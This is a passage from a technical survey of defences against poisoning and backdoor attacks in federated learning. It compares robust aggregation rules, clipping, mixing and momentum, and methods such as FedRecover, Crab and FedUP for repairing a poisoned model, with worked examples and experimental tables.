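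They also checked the explanation by measuring the size of $H\delta$ after each of ten attacks on a Fashion-MNIST model. It was 3.56 after the first attack, in round 5, and the damage faded rapidly. The damage from the other nine attacks persisted, and $H\delta$ never exceeded 0.07 after any of them. In round 5 the model was still learning the basics, and honest updates were probably changing nearly all its parameters. This agrees with Tolpegin and colleagues' result that early attacks are the easiest to recover from, although one early attack isn't much evidence.

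The server cannot see $H$, which depends on the clients' data, so Sun and colleagues' method, FL-WBC, has the honest clients counter the attack. Each client tracks how its parameters change from one batch to the next. Where the change is nearly constant, the error is probably flat, and the client adds random noise to those parameters. The noise disrupts the attack's lingering effect on them and should do little harm to what the model has learned from honest data.

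With one target image, FL-WBC removed the attack's effect within one clean round on even data and within five on uneven data, while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening recovery on uneven data to two rounds lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. FL-WBC therefore removes the targeted errors sooner but can itself reduce ordinary accuracy, and every honest client has to run it during training, whether or not anyone is attacking.

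The training schedule also limits how much damage clean rounds can repair. Dou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.15 for 1,000 rounds, followed by 250 rounds at half that rate and 250 at a quarter. A server that removes the last attacker after round 1,250 has a sixth of the rounds left, but they account for only 5% of the learning rate summed over all rounds. In a direction with a curvature of 0.1, about 39% of the damage would remain at the end, compared with about 6% if the attacker had left after round 1,000. The server could raise the learning rate again after a late removal, but training would then take more rounds.

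FLDetector restarts training with a new model after removing malicious clients, so no damage from their earlier updates remains. If the removal happens in round 50 of 1,500, restarting discards only about 3% of the planned rounds, which is worthwhile to eliminate a backdoor that might never fade. If it happens in round 1,400, restarting nearly doubles the total amount of training.

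## Aggregation rules for attackers who cannot be identified

A server that cannot identify malicious clients can limit their influence by combining updates with a robust rule instead of averaging them. The server doesn't label any client as malicious, so it needs no evidence from earlier rounds and never permanently expels an honest client by mistake. But a rule that discounts unusual updates also discounts unusual honest ones in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking.

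### Median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum

Suppose the model has one parameter and there are five clients. Four are honest and send updates of 1, 2, 4 and 5, which average 3. The fifth is malicious and sends −20. The plain average of all five is −1.6, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one. If four honest clients send 1, 2, 4 and 5 for a parameter and an attacker sends −20, the median is 2. It would still be 2 if the attacker sent −1,000,000.

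The trimmed mean removes the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the other $n-2f$. With $f = 1$, it removes −20 and 5 and returns $(1+2+4)/3 \approx 2.33$. It discards an honest client's 5 because the server doesn't know whether the attacker's value will be high or low, so it has to trim both ends.

Multi-Krum compares whole updates. It scores each update by its average squared distance to the $n-f$ nearest updates, counting the update itself. It then averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Krum is the special case $m = 1$. In the example, the values 2 and 4 score 3.5, the values 1 and 5 score 6.5, and −20 scores about 375. With $m = n-f = 4$, Multi-Krum drops −20 and averages the other four values to get 3.

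A subtler attacker does better against Multi-Krum. If it sends 0 instead of −20, its score is 5.25, while the honest client that sent 5 now scores 6.5. So Multi-Krum drops that client, keeps the attacker and returns 1.75. The median and the trimmed mean don't change.

Distances between whole updates also hide large changes to single parameters. If two honest updates to a million-parameter model differ by 0.01 in every parameter, the distance between them is 10. An attacker can stay within that distance and still shift one parameter by 10, a thousand times the honest difference. The median and the trimmed mean limit each parameter separately, so this attack doesn't work against them.

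Theorists compare such rules by a robustness coefficient, $\kappa$. If the rule $A$ turns the updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into one, then for every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients, with average update $\bar x_S$,

$$\|A(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar x_S\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar x_S\|^2.$$

Any group of $n-f$ clients could be the honest one, so the rule's output must be close to every such group's average, relative to the spread within that group. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, were the first to prove that Multi-Krum has a finite $\kappa$. By their formulas, with 100 clients and $f = 10$, Multi-Krum's $\kappa$ is between 0.5 and 2.6 when $m = 90$ and Krum's is between 1.2 and 6.6, while the lower bound for any rule is 0.125.

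### The cost when nobody attacks

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out that a server that always outputs zero is immune to attack but learns nothing. Practical rules learn more, but they can still discard useful updates from honest clients. Suppose five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The mean is 1, but the median, the trimmed mean with $f = 1$ and Multi-Krum all give 0. If the fifth client is the only one with examples of some class, the model doesn't learn from those examples.

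The loss can be worse with several parameters. If three honest clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the mean moves every parameter by $1/3$. The coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$, so the model does not change even though every client sent a nonzero update.

No cleverer rule avoids the loss in the first example. The four clients that sent 0 could be the entire honest group. They agree exactly, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and any rule with a finite $\kappa$ for one attacker has to return 0. If the client that sent 5 was honest after all, the correct answer was 1. The squared error is then 1 and the variance of the five values is 4, a ratio of 1/4. With $f$ honest clients on one side and $n-f$ on the other, the same calculation gives

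$$\frac{f}{n-f}.$$

In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove that this loss is general and that a rule's worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers it is built to tolerate. Their lower bound is the ratio above, and the trimmed mean meets it exactly. For 100 clients, the bound is 0.05 times the variance with $f = 5$ and 0.25 times with $f = 20$. The median has no $f$ to set and always behaves like a trimmed mean built to tolerate the largest possible minority, here 49 attackers, so its worst-case error is 49/51 (0.96) times the variance.

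Yang and colleagues also show that these errors don't cancel out during training. They prove tight lower bounds on the convergence of gradient descent with a robust rule, both for non-convex loss functions in general and for those that also satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum.

These are worst cases, and the accuracy loss depends on both the spread and the shape of the honest updates. If the clients send −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the updates are spread out but symmetric, so the mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all 0. The loss comes from asymmetry, such as when a few clients with rare data push the model in one direction and no other clients push it the opposite way.

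### Setting f too low or too high

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum need the number of attackers to tolerate, $\hat f$, before training starts, when the server does not know the actual number, $f$. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) studied what happens when $\hat f$ differs from $f$ in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*.

If $\hat f$ is too low, the damage may be unlimited. Given two huge values, a trimmed mean with $\hat f = 1$ removes only one and includes the other in the average. Chen and colleagues construct a simple training problem in which the error then grows without bound, whatever the starting model or step size.

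If $\hat f$ is high enough, the best achievable $\kappa$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f},$$

and so is the error that remains after training on heterogeneous data. The formula reduces to the limit of Yang and colleagues when $f = 0$. In the worst case behind it, the malicious clients do nothing visibly wrong. They train normally on the same data as the majority, which makes $\hat f$ honest clients with different data look like outliers.

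Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, either all honest or with four sending random noise. The table gives the test accuracy for strongly uneven and nearly even data.

| Attackers tolerated ($\hat f$) | No attackers, uneven data | No attackers, even data | Four attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 66% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
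| 1 | 62% | 79% | 13% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 80% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 52% | 78% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 48% | 78% | 55% | 76% |
| 5 | 47% | 78% | 50% | 76% |
| 6 | 45% | 78% | 48% | 74% |
| 7 | 43% | 78% | 44% | 74% |

With four attackers, the model learns with $\hat f = 4$ but not with $\hat f = 3$. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so all four attackers' noise has the same sign for only about one parameter in eight. Setting $\hat f = 3$ should already remove all the noise from the other parameters, but the noise left in that eighth is enough to ruin training.

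Setting $\hat f$ too high lowers accuracy, especially on uneven data. When there are no attackers, setting it to seven lowers accuracy by about 2 points on even data and 22 on uneven data.

On uneven data with $\hat f = 4$, the model did better with four attackers (55%) than with none (48%), probably because random noise is easy to trim. The rule removes eight of the 16 values for each parameter, and when four of those are noise, it removes only four honest values instead of eight. Malicious values within the honest range would be harder to trim, so the results under attack are close to a best case. Chen and colleagues did not train a model with only the 12 honest clients, so the drop from 66% to 55% combines the loss of four clients' data, the accuracy lost to the rule itself, and any remaining harm from the attack.

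### Choosing f in practice

$\hat f$ should be the largest number of attackers the operator considers plausible in a single round, because a guess that is too low can ruin the model, while one that is too high usually only reduces accuracy somewhat. When the server samples its clients, this maximum is higher than the average number of attackers per round. Suppose 2% of a large population is malicious and each round samples 50 clients. A round contains one attacker on average, but in 1,000 rounds about three will contain five or more. Setting $\hat f = 6$ leaves about a 6% chance that at least one of those rounds contains more than six attackers. Capping the length of each update is also sensible because it limits the damage in such a round.

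To measure how much this protection lowers accuracy, the operator can train with several values of $\hat f$ on trusted clients, or on a simulated federation with similarly uneven data, and compare the accuracy on each class. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, protecting against four attackers among 16 clients lowers accuracy by 2 points on even data, which many operators would accept, and by 17 points on uneven data, which few would.

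With only six hospitals, the server has little room in choosing $\hat f$. The trimmed mean averages four of the six values for each parameter when $\hat f = 1$, and only two when $\hat f = 2$. Tolerating each additional attacker therefore discards more honest values. Evidence that proves a client malicious is valuable because the server can expel that client, lower $\hat f$ by one, and keep more of the honest values.

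### Momentum and mixing

Honest updates vary partly because batches are chosen at random, and clients can reduce that part of the variation themselves. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy et al., 2020) shows that robust rules can fail without any attackers, even when all clients have the same distribution of data. For example, suppose a client's gradient is 5 when its batch contains a rare kind of example, which has a probability of 20%, and 0 otherwise. The average gradient is 1. With five clients, the median is 5 only if at least three draw the rare example in the same round, which happens in about 6% of rounds, so the average step is 0.29 instead of 1. With many clients, the median is almost always 0.

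Momentum largely fixes this. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, for instance 0.9 times its previous message plus 0.1 times the new gradient. After enough rounds, every client's message varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.46 instead of 2, and the median lies much closer to the mean. Malicious updates must also fall within a narrower range to resemble honest ones. In experiments on two MNIST-style datasets and CIFAR-10 under four attacks, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* (2022) reports the best results from combining robust averaging with momentum.

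Momentum does not remove differences between clients that come from heterogeneous data. If one client's data always produce an update of 5 and the other four clients' data always produce 0, the running averages are still 5 and 0. Clients also need to take part regularly to build up a useful average, which hospitals can do but a phone that trains once a month cannot.

Mixing reduces the spread between clients' updates within a round. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies the median or another robust rule. Suppose five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, and $f = 1$. The mean is 2 and the median is 0. After mixing, each 0 becomes 1.25 (the average of three zeros and a 5) and each 5 becomes 2.5. The median is now 1.25, which is closer to the original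 mean of 2.

Mixing also improves the guarantee when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 clients, mixing lowers the known upper limit on the median's $\kappa$ from about 4.1 to 0.41. With ten attackers, the same general formula raises the limit from 5.1 to 5.4, although the actual errors may be smaller than either figure. Mixing cannot help when the updates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, because every rule that tolerates one attacker must then return 0.

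### Adaptive clipping

Many experiments with robust rules first clip the updates, capping their length at a fixed value. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) shows that fixed clipping is unreliable. On MNIST with 15 clients and strongly uneven data, a limit of 2 was the best of the four tested when three clients were malicious, but accuracy fell below 50% with four malicious clients. The same limit worked against attackers that reversed their gradients but failed against attackers that falsified labels. Fixed clipping also breaks the formal guarantee. If all honest clients send the same vector of length 10 and the limit is 2, the server takes a step of at most 2, even though the honest clients agree.

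Their method sets the limit anew in each round from the updates themselves. The server ranks the updates by length and shortens the longest $k$ to the length of the next one, where

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor.$$

With 15 clients and $f = 3$, $k$ is 4, so the four longest updates are cut to the length of the fifth. The robust rule's output then cannot be longer than the longest honest update. Adaptive clipping at most triples the rule's $\kappa$, so it looks slightly worse than no clipping in theory, but it did much better in experiments. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, one of them malicious. Each figure is the best accuracy reached during training under the most harmful of five attacks. Both rules already include mixing.

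| Rule and data | No clipping | Adaptive clipping | Averaging, no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, uneven | 51.6% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Geometric median, uneven | 41.2% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
| Trimmed mean, very uneven | 40.7% | 60.5% | 70% |
| Geometric median, very uneven | 16.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

Adaptive clipping recovers 65% to 81% of the lost accuracy, depending on the row, and leaves a gap of 9 to 10 points. Missing data explains little of that gap unless the malicious client's data were unusual, because losing a seventeenth of the examples lowers accuracy by less than half a point on the learning curve used earlier.

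Allouah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the starting model. If honest gradients are small at the start, clipping prevents attackers from pushing the model far away. Earlier worst-case theory did not account for this. When they multiplied the starting parameters by five, accuracy on MNIST fell to about 10% with or without clipping, but plain averaging without attackers did about as badly. Their theorem explains only part of the experimental gain. It applies when the share of attackers is just below the breakdown point, and in a federation of fewer than 640 clients, at most one value of $f$ meets this condition.

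The experiments also show that a defence's success can depend on how similar the clients' data are. On MNIST with ten honest clients and one attacker, rules without clipping did about as well as rules with it when the data were moderately uneven. On more uneven data, accuracy fell below 65% without clipping but stayed just below 98% with adaptive clipping. On extremely uneven data, it fell to about 15% without clipping but stayed above 85% with adaptive clipping. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) notes that early analyses of robust rules typically assumed identically distributed data. A defence that has passed tests only under that assumption may therefore fail in a federation of real hospitals or phones.

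### Arbitrary updates and poisoned data

Most of the theory above measures error on the honest clients' training data, but users care about error on new data. In *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) find that the kind of attacker matters more for error on new data than for training error. Earlier work had shown that clients sending arbitrary updates and clients training normally on poisoned data cause similar training errors, but in experiments, arbitrary updates repeatedly led to worse results on new data.

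Boudou and colleagues explain the difference through stability. A training method is stable if replacing one honest training example hardly changes the final model's loss on any example. Stable methods have a small gap between training error and expected error on new data. For convex errors and a near-optimal robust rule, they show that poisoned data worsen stability by an amount proportional to $f/(n-f)$. For arbitrary updates, their upper bound on this effect is proportional to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the two expressions equal 0.25 and 0.58 with $f=20$ attackers among $n=100$ clients, and 0.82 and 2.12 with 45 attackers.

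A client that trains on poisoned data still follows the prescribed procedure, so a small change in the global model changes its update only a little, whereas a client that can send anything may send a completely different update after the same change. Boudou and colleagues also designed an attack using arbitrary updates that caused more instability in numerical experiments than the best possible poisoning attack. This is evidence that arbitrary updates do more harm, which an upper limit alone would not prove.

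A model can therefore seem to have recovered when measured on the honest clients' training data and still do worse on new examples. Boudou and colleagues suggest requiring clients to supply zero-knowledge proofs, which give cryptographic evidence, without revealing the data, that an update came from a dataset the client committed to earlier. Attackers could then only poison their data, rather than send any update they chose. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule against the poisoned data.

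### How many attackers to expect

A federation may not need a robust rule, which can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that the share of malicious clients in large production systems is realistically so small that simple defences with little overhead are enough. Their CIFAR-10 results support this. Without an attack, the median reduced accuracy by 2.4 points, while falsified labels from 0.1% of clients reduced the accuracy of plain averaging by only 1.5 points, so the median does more harm than the attack. The trimmed mean would be a better choice because it lost no measurable accuracy in their test without an attack.

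Peng and colleagues argue in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) that the plain mean can have a smaller error than robust rules when labels are poisoned and clients' data is heterogeneous. A client that trains normally on false labels sends an update of roughly ordinary size, so averaging dilutes its effect. Robust rules, however, keep discarding updates from honest clients with unusual data.

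Neither argument covers attackers who can send any update. In the CIFAR-10 tests of adaptive clipping, with one such client among 17, the unclipped rules ended 25 to 54 points below attack-free averaging, although each was built to tolerate one. One malicious member of a small consortium is a larger share of clients than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, and an attacker who can register fake clients can raise its share in a large federation too. Their estimate also concerns overall accuracy, which a backdoor can succeed without lowering.

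Plain averaging with a cap on update length, or a lightly trimmed mean, is a reasonable default against untargeted attacks when a federation has millions of phones and its operator controls registration. In a small group with uneven data, a single attacker can do more damage and a robust rule reduces accuracy more, so such a group gains the most from mixing, adaptive clipping and checks on who may join.

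## Repairing a model that has already been poisoned

When a server identifies attackers late, their past updates still affect the model. This effect is called residual influence. An operator who cannot rely on further training with honest clients to remove it has to go back to an earlier model, correct the current one, or train a new one.

### Why deleting the attackers' updates is not enough

If the server has kept every update it received, it could delete the attackers' updates, start from the original model and reapply the honest updates in the same order. But every honest update computed after the first malicious one is a correction to a poisoned model.

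For example, suppose the model has one parameter, $w$, and the honest clients' error is $(w-3)^2/2$, so each of them sends the gradient $w - 3$. The learning rate is 0.5 and training starts at $w = 0$. Without an attack, $w$ moves half the remaining distance to 3 in each round. Now suppose attackers lower $w$ by 3 in every round, whatever the honest clients send.

| After round | Attacked model | Training without the attack | Replay of the stored honest updates |
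|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −6 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −9 | 2.625 | 9 |

In round 2, the honest clients received a model at −3 and sent the gradient −6, which moves the model up by 3. In the replay, the model is already at 1.5 when the server applies this update, so the step overshoots. The third step is even larger, and the replayed model ends up further from 3 than the model the server started with. Subtracting the attackers' contributions from the final model doesn't help either, because that also leaves a sum of corrections to a poisoned model.

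Cao and colleagues tried this kind of replay on two sets of images, a set of shopping records, and a set of smartphone sensor readings. The resulting models did little better than random guessing.

### Retraining from scratch

If the detector found every attacker, retraining from scratch removes all of their influence because the server discards the old updates together with the old model. Nearly all work on repair therefore uses the retrained model as its reference.

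Clients do most of the work when a model is retrained from scratch. In the MNIST experiments of Cao and colleagues, training took 2,000 rounds with 100 clients. If the server expels 20 of them, the other 80 have to compute and send 160,000 updates again. Nguyen and Pham (2026) point out in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* that participation is often intermittent or voluntary, so a server cannot count on all its retained clients after training has ended. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) note in *FedUP* that nobody can safely use the compromised model while its replacement is training.

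Retraining is the obvious choice for a federation of six hospitals with a small model. The methods below are for federations in which repeating the training would take weeks or drain millions of batteries.

### How FedRecover estimates the missing updates

FedRecover, the method of Cao and colleagues, also starts from the initial model and repeats every round without the detected attackers. In most rounds, however, the server uses the stored history to estimate what each remaining client would have sent, instead of contacting the clients.

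Let $\bar w_t$ be the global model in round $t$ of the original, poisoned training, and $\bar g_i^t$ the gradient that client $i$ sent then. Let $\hat w_t$ be the model in round $t$ of the recovery. The gradient that client $i$ would compute on this model is

$$g_i^t = \bar g_i^t + H_i^t\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t).$$

The matrix $H_i^t$ is the client's Hessian, averaged along the straight line between the two models. Multiplying it by the difference between the models gives the difference between the gradients. If the gradient changes smoothly, the formula is exact, by a version of the mean value theorem.

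In the example above, the gradient $w-3$ rises by 1 for each unit of $w$, so $H = 1$. The stored gradient for round 2 is −6, computed when the model was at −3. The recovered model is at 1.5, which is 4.5 higher, so the corrected gradient is $-6 + 4.5 = -1.5$ and the model moves to 2.25. In round 3, the server adds 8.25 to the stored gradient of −9 to get −0.75, and the model moves to 2.625. The corrected replay follows the clean training exactly.

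The server does not have $H_i^t$ and could not store it for a neural network, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries. FedRecover uses L-BFGS, as *FLDetector* does, to estimate the product $H_i^t(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$ directly. The method needs a few past rounds for which the server has both the stored gradient and the exact new one. With one parameter, one such round is enough. If the models differed by 4.5 and the gradients by 4.5, the estimate of $H$ is $4.5/4.5 = 1$. FedRecover keeps the two latest pairs of model and gradient differences for each client.

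*FLDetector* uses one matrix for all clients, but when Cao and colleagues tried this for recovery, the recovered model's accuracy could fall almost to that of random guessing. A detector only has to tell predictable clients from unpredictable ones, whereas errors in recovery enter the model and affect every later round.

### Four reasons to ask the clients

Estimation errors build up, and the curvature estimates go out of date as the model moves. The server therefore asks for exact updates in four situations:

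- **Warm-up.** All retained clients compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, which gives L-BFGS its first pairs of differences.
- **Periodic correction.** After that, they do so in every tenth round. This replaces old differences with new ones.
- **Abnormality fixing.** If any entry of a client's estimated update exceeds a threshold, the server asks that client alone for the exact update. The threshold comes from the stored history, and at most one in a million entries of the retained clients' original updates exceeds it in any round.
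- **Final tuning.** All retained clients compute exact updates in the last five rounds, so that training does not end on an estimate.

Leaving aside abnormality fixing, whose frequency depends on the data, the number of exact rounds for a training run of $T$ rounds is

$$T_w + T_f + \left\lfloor \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} \right\rfloor,$$

where $T_w$ is the number of warm-up rounds, $T_f$ the number of final rounds and $T_c$ the spacing of the corrections. With 2,000 rounds this gives $20 + 5 + 197 = 222$, a saving of 88.9%. The 80 retained clients then send 17,760 updates instead of 160,000. Cao and colleagues measured savings of 87% to 89% on MNIST, so abnormality fixing added few requests there. In the one experiment where they looked at clients separately, each saved between 88.5% and 88.9%, so no client had to do much more than the others. When clients' data differ more, the estimates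 exceed the threshold more often and the saving shrinks.

Leaving out one of these measures shows what it contributes. The next table gives the test error after an untargeted attack on MNIST and on Purchase, a shopping-record dataset with 100 classes.

| Variant of FedRecover | Test error, MNIST | Test error, Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7% | 13% |
| Without periodic correction | 37% | 35% |
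| Without abnormality fixing | 26% | 14% |
| Without final tuning | 9% | 18% |

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the estimates are needed by keeping only the exact rounds and skipping the others, which amounts to a short retraining. The error on MNIST was between 52% and 68%, compared with 5% to 10% for FedRecover. This comparison is somewhat unfair to short retraining, because each client processed only one batch of 32 images per round at a low learning rate. When clients processed 50 batches per round, retraining converged in 35% fewer rounds than FedRecover, though the clients did more than 30 times as much computation. That trade might suit a federation whose clients have fast processors and slow connections.

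### What the theorem covers

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the recovered model $\hat w_t$ and the retrained model, written here as $w_t^{\text{re}}$. They assume that every client's error function is smooth and strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\mu$, and that the estimate of each gradient is off by at most $M$. The server averages the updates, uses no abnormality fixing, has found all the attackers, and keeps the learning rate $\eta$ small enough. Then

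$$\|\hat w_t - w_t^{\text{re}}\| \le \rho^t\,\|\hat w_0 - w_0^{\text{re}}\| + \frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\eta M, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu}.$$

The proof compares the recovered and retrained models round by round. Each round multiplies the distance between them by at most $\rho$, which is below 1 because both models move towards the same minimum, and adds at most $\eta M$ from the estimation error. If $\eta\mu = 0.01$ and both runs start from the same model, then $\rho \approx 0.995$ and the distance never exceeds about $200\,\eta M$, because at that distance each round shrinks it by at least as much as the estimation error can add. With perfect estimates, $M = 0$ and the recovered model converges to the retrained one.

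The bound adds $\eta M$ in every round, even when the clients compute exact updates, so it can't be used to choose how often to request those updates. Strong convexity is a more serious restriction, because with a strongly convex error, continued honest training would also reach the right minimum. The theorem therefore covers the case in which repair is least necessary. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may fail for neural networks, and the evidence for using FedRecover on them is experimental.

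### FedRecover and retraining on MNIST

In the MNIST test, 40 of the 100 clients were backdoor attackers, and the server used a trimmed mean that cut 20 values from each end, too few for 40 attackers. FedRecover and retraining both ended with an attack success rate of 1% and a test error of 7%, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work.

Both models may still fall short of the full-federation baseline, because they lack the 40 expelled clients' data and keep the trimmed mean. On the learning curve used earlier, a model with 7% error after losing 40% of its examples would have had about 6% error with all of them. This estimate is only illustrative, because Cao and colleagues did not train a model with all 100 clients honest. Their results do give an idea of how much the trimmed mean adds to the error. After an untargeted attack by 20 clients, FedRecover ended with 5% error under plain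 averaging, 7% under the trimmed mean and 8% under the median. Operators who are certain that they have found every attacker may therefore reduce error by a few percentage points by switching to plain averaging for the repair.

It is rare to know exactly which clients are malicious, so FedRecover was also tested with imperfect detection. The experiments separately varied the share of attackers that the detector missed and the share of honest clients that it wrongly flagged, each from zero to a half. FedRecover's error stayed almost the same as that of retraining, except under plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers.

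Detection errors also make the retrained reference model less accurate, so a recovered model with the same error may be equally damaged. If detection misses 40% of 20 attackers, eight malicious clients attack in every round of retraining. In FedRecover, these clients can send new malicious updates only when the server asks for exact updates, but the server still estimates their updates in the other rounds starting from the malicious ones it stored.

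Attackers who escape detection can also scale up their backdoor updates to make up for those who were removed. In one test, for example, each attacker multiplied its update by 50 instead of 10 when four of the 20 remained. The test error rose slightly as the detector missed more attackers, but the attack success rate stayed low. The server was using the trimmed mean, which discards most such extreme values, so this result supports keeping a robust aggregation rule during the repair whenever the detector may have missed an attacker.

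### Fine-tuning on clean examples

A much simpler option, if the server has its own clean data, is to fine-tune the poisoned model, which means training it further on that data. This requires no client involvement or stored history. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean MNIST images, less than 2% of the training set, to match FedRecover on both test error and attack success rate.

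As with FLTrust's clean dataset, however, the examples must resemble the clients' private data. When Cao and colleagues kept 1,000 images but made some classes much more common than others, the fine-tuned model had a far higher test error. MNIST is also an easy task, and harder tasks would probably need more examples.

### Keeping less of the history

FedRecover's largest demand on the operator is storage. The server has to keep every client's update from every round, which took up to 200 gigabytes in these experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds with a small image network, would require about 100 terabytes. The stored updates are also a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training. A server that uses secure aggregation has no access to the individual updates it would need to store.

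*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes Crab, a method that keeps 60% of the rounds and, within each of those, the updates of 70% of the clients. This reduces the archive to 42% of its full size. The server keeps the rounds in which the model's predictions changed most, and the clients whose updates were closest in direction to the combined update.

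After detection, Crab returns to a stored model rather than the initial one. For each stored model, the server adds up how far the attackers had shifted the combined updates by that point. It then picks the latest model for which this sum is at most 30% of the honest clients' accumulated influence. From there, the retained clients train again in each of the remaining stored rounds. The server keeps the direction of the new update but scales it to the length of the old one, assuming that the old length shows how far the model needed to move at that stage.

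In the hardest MNIST test, half of the 20 clients planted a backdoor, and the poisoned model's accuracy fell to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, while retraining reached 93.3%. The attack success rate fell to about 10%, which is also about what a clean model would score, because Jiang and colleagues count all triggered images, including those that really belong to the attacker's target class. Cao and colleagues leave those images out, so their 1% is comparable to this 10%.

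Crab's client selection may explain part of the five-point gap. When half the clients are malicious, the combined update partly reflects the attack, so selecting clients by their similarity to it can favour attackers. The server keeps 14 of the 20 clients' updates per round. If all ten attackers are among those 14, the recovery can use only four honest clients' updates for that round.

Most of Crab's saving comes from skipping 40% of the rounds rather than from resuming at a later model. With half the clients malicious, Crab resumed from the second or third of 40 rounds, and with fewer attackers, from the fifth to the seventh. When Jiang and colleagues let the server start from much later models, accuracy fluctuated and dropped noticeably.

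The word "certified" in the Crab paper's title refers to a theorem that limits the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, partly because the proof adds up how far each model can move from a common starting point, so the bound grows with the number of rounds. The proof also assumes that the retrained model starts from the same rollback model as Crab, not a fresh one, so the theorem doesn't measure any residual influence in the rollback model, which both models share.

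### Repair from the last round alone

FedUP, Romandini and colleagues' method, needs only the models that clients sent in the latest round. It looks for the parameters that differ between the attackers' models and the honest clients' models, sets them to zero, and has the honest clients retrain them.

The server first averages the honest clients' models and the malicious clients' models separately. It then scores each parameter by squaring the difference between the two averages and multiplying the result by the parameter's size in the global model. Suppose one parameter is 0.8 in both the global model and the honest average, and 1.2 in the malicious average. Its score is $0.4^2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. If another parameter is 0.05 in both the global model and the honest average, and 0.55 in the malicious average, its score is only $0.5^2 \times 0.05 = 0.0125$, because a parameter that small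 has little effect on the output. In each selected layer, the server sets the highest-scoring parameters of the honest average to zero. It does this to roughly 10% of the layer's parameters when the clients' data are alike and 5% when they are not.

The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. "Attacker's labels" is the share of the malicious clients' falsified examples that the model assigns to the false label. The figure in brackets is the same share for a retrained model.

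| Attack and data | Attacker's labels, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after | Rounds needed: FedUP and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 6 attackers, even | 60% → 5% (4%) | 80% → 78% | 2 and 42 |
| False labels, 6 attackers, uneven | 37% → 11% (11%) | 79% → 77% | 4 and 75 |
| Backdoor, 9 attackers, even | 93% → 3% (2%) | 75% → 74% | 3 and 37 |
| Backdoor, 9 attackers, uneven | 90% → 3% (2%) | 73% → 71% | 2 and 47 |

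Across 30 such settings, FedUP needed between one and four rounds, and retraining needed between 19 and 75. For planning, Romandini and colleagues suggest an upper limit on FedUP rounds equal to the number of retraining rounds times the share of parameters set to zero, rounded up. The second row of the table exceeds this limit, although they report that it held everywhere. The server set 3% of the parameters to zero in that case, so the limit was $75 \times 0.03 = 2.25$, or three rounds after rounding up, but the repair took four.

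Their tables give the retrained model's result for the attacker's labels but not its test accuracy, so they compare the repaired model's test accuracy with the poisoned model's. The poisoned model is a reasonable substitute for the retrained one after a backdoor attack, which hardly lowers accuracy, but a poor one after an attack that lowers it substantially. In two of the settings with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy rose from 84% to 88% during the repair. The poisoned model was evidently well below what the honest clients could achieve, so matching its accuracy would not have counted as recovery.

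When the server treated one honest client as an attacker, FedUP brought test accuracy back to within two points of its earlier value after two to five rounds. The method depends on an honest majority because it has no other way to identify the reliable average.

Attackers can also exploit the repair process. If every detection triggers an immediate repair, an adversary with many accounts can let them be caught one after another and keep the model constantly in recovery. FedUP therefore sets a minimum number of rounds between repairs, for example ten, and handles all the attackers detected in that interval together. The same precaution makes sense for any other method.

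### Pushing the model back with clean data

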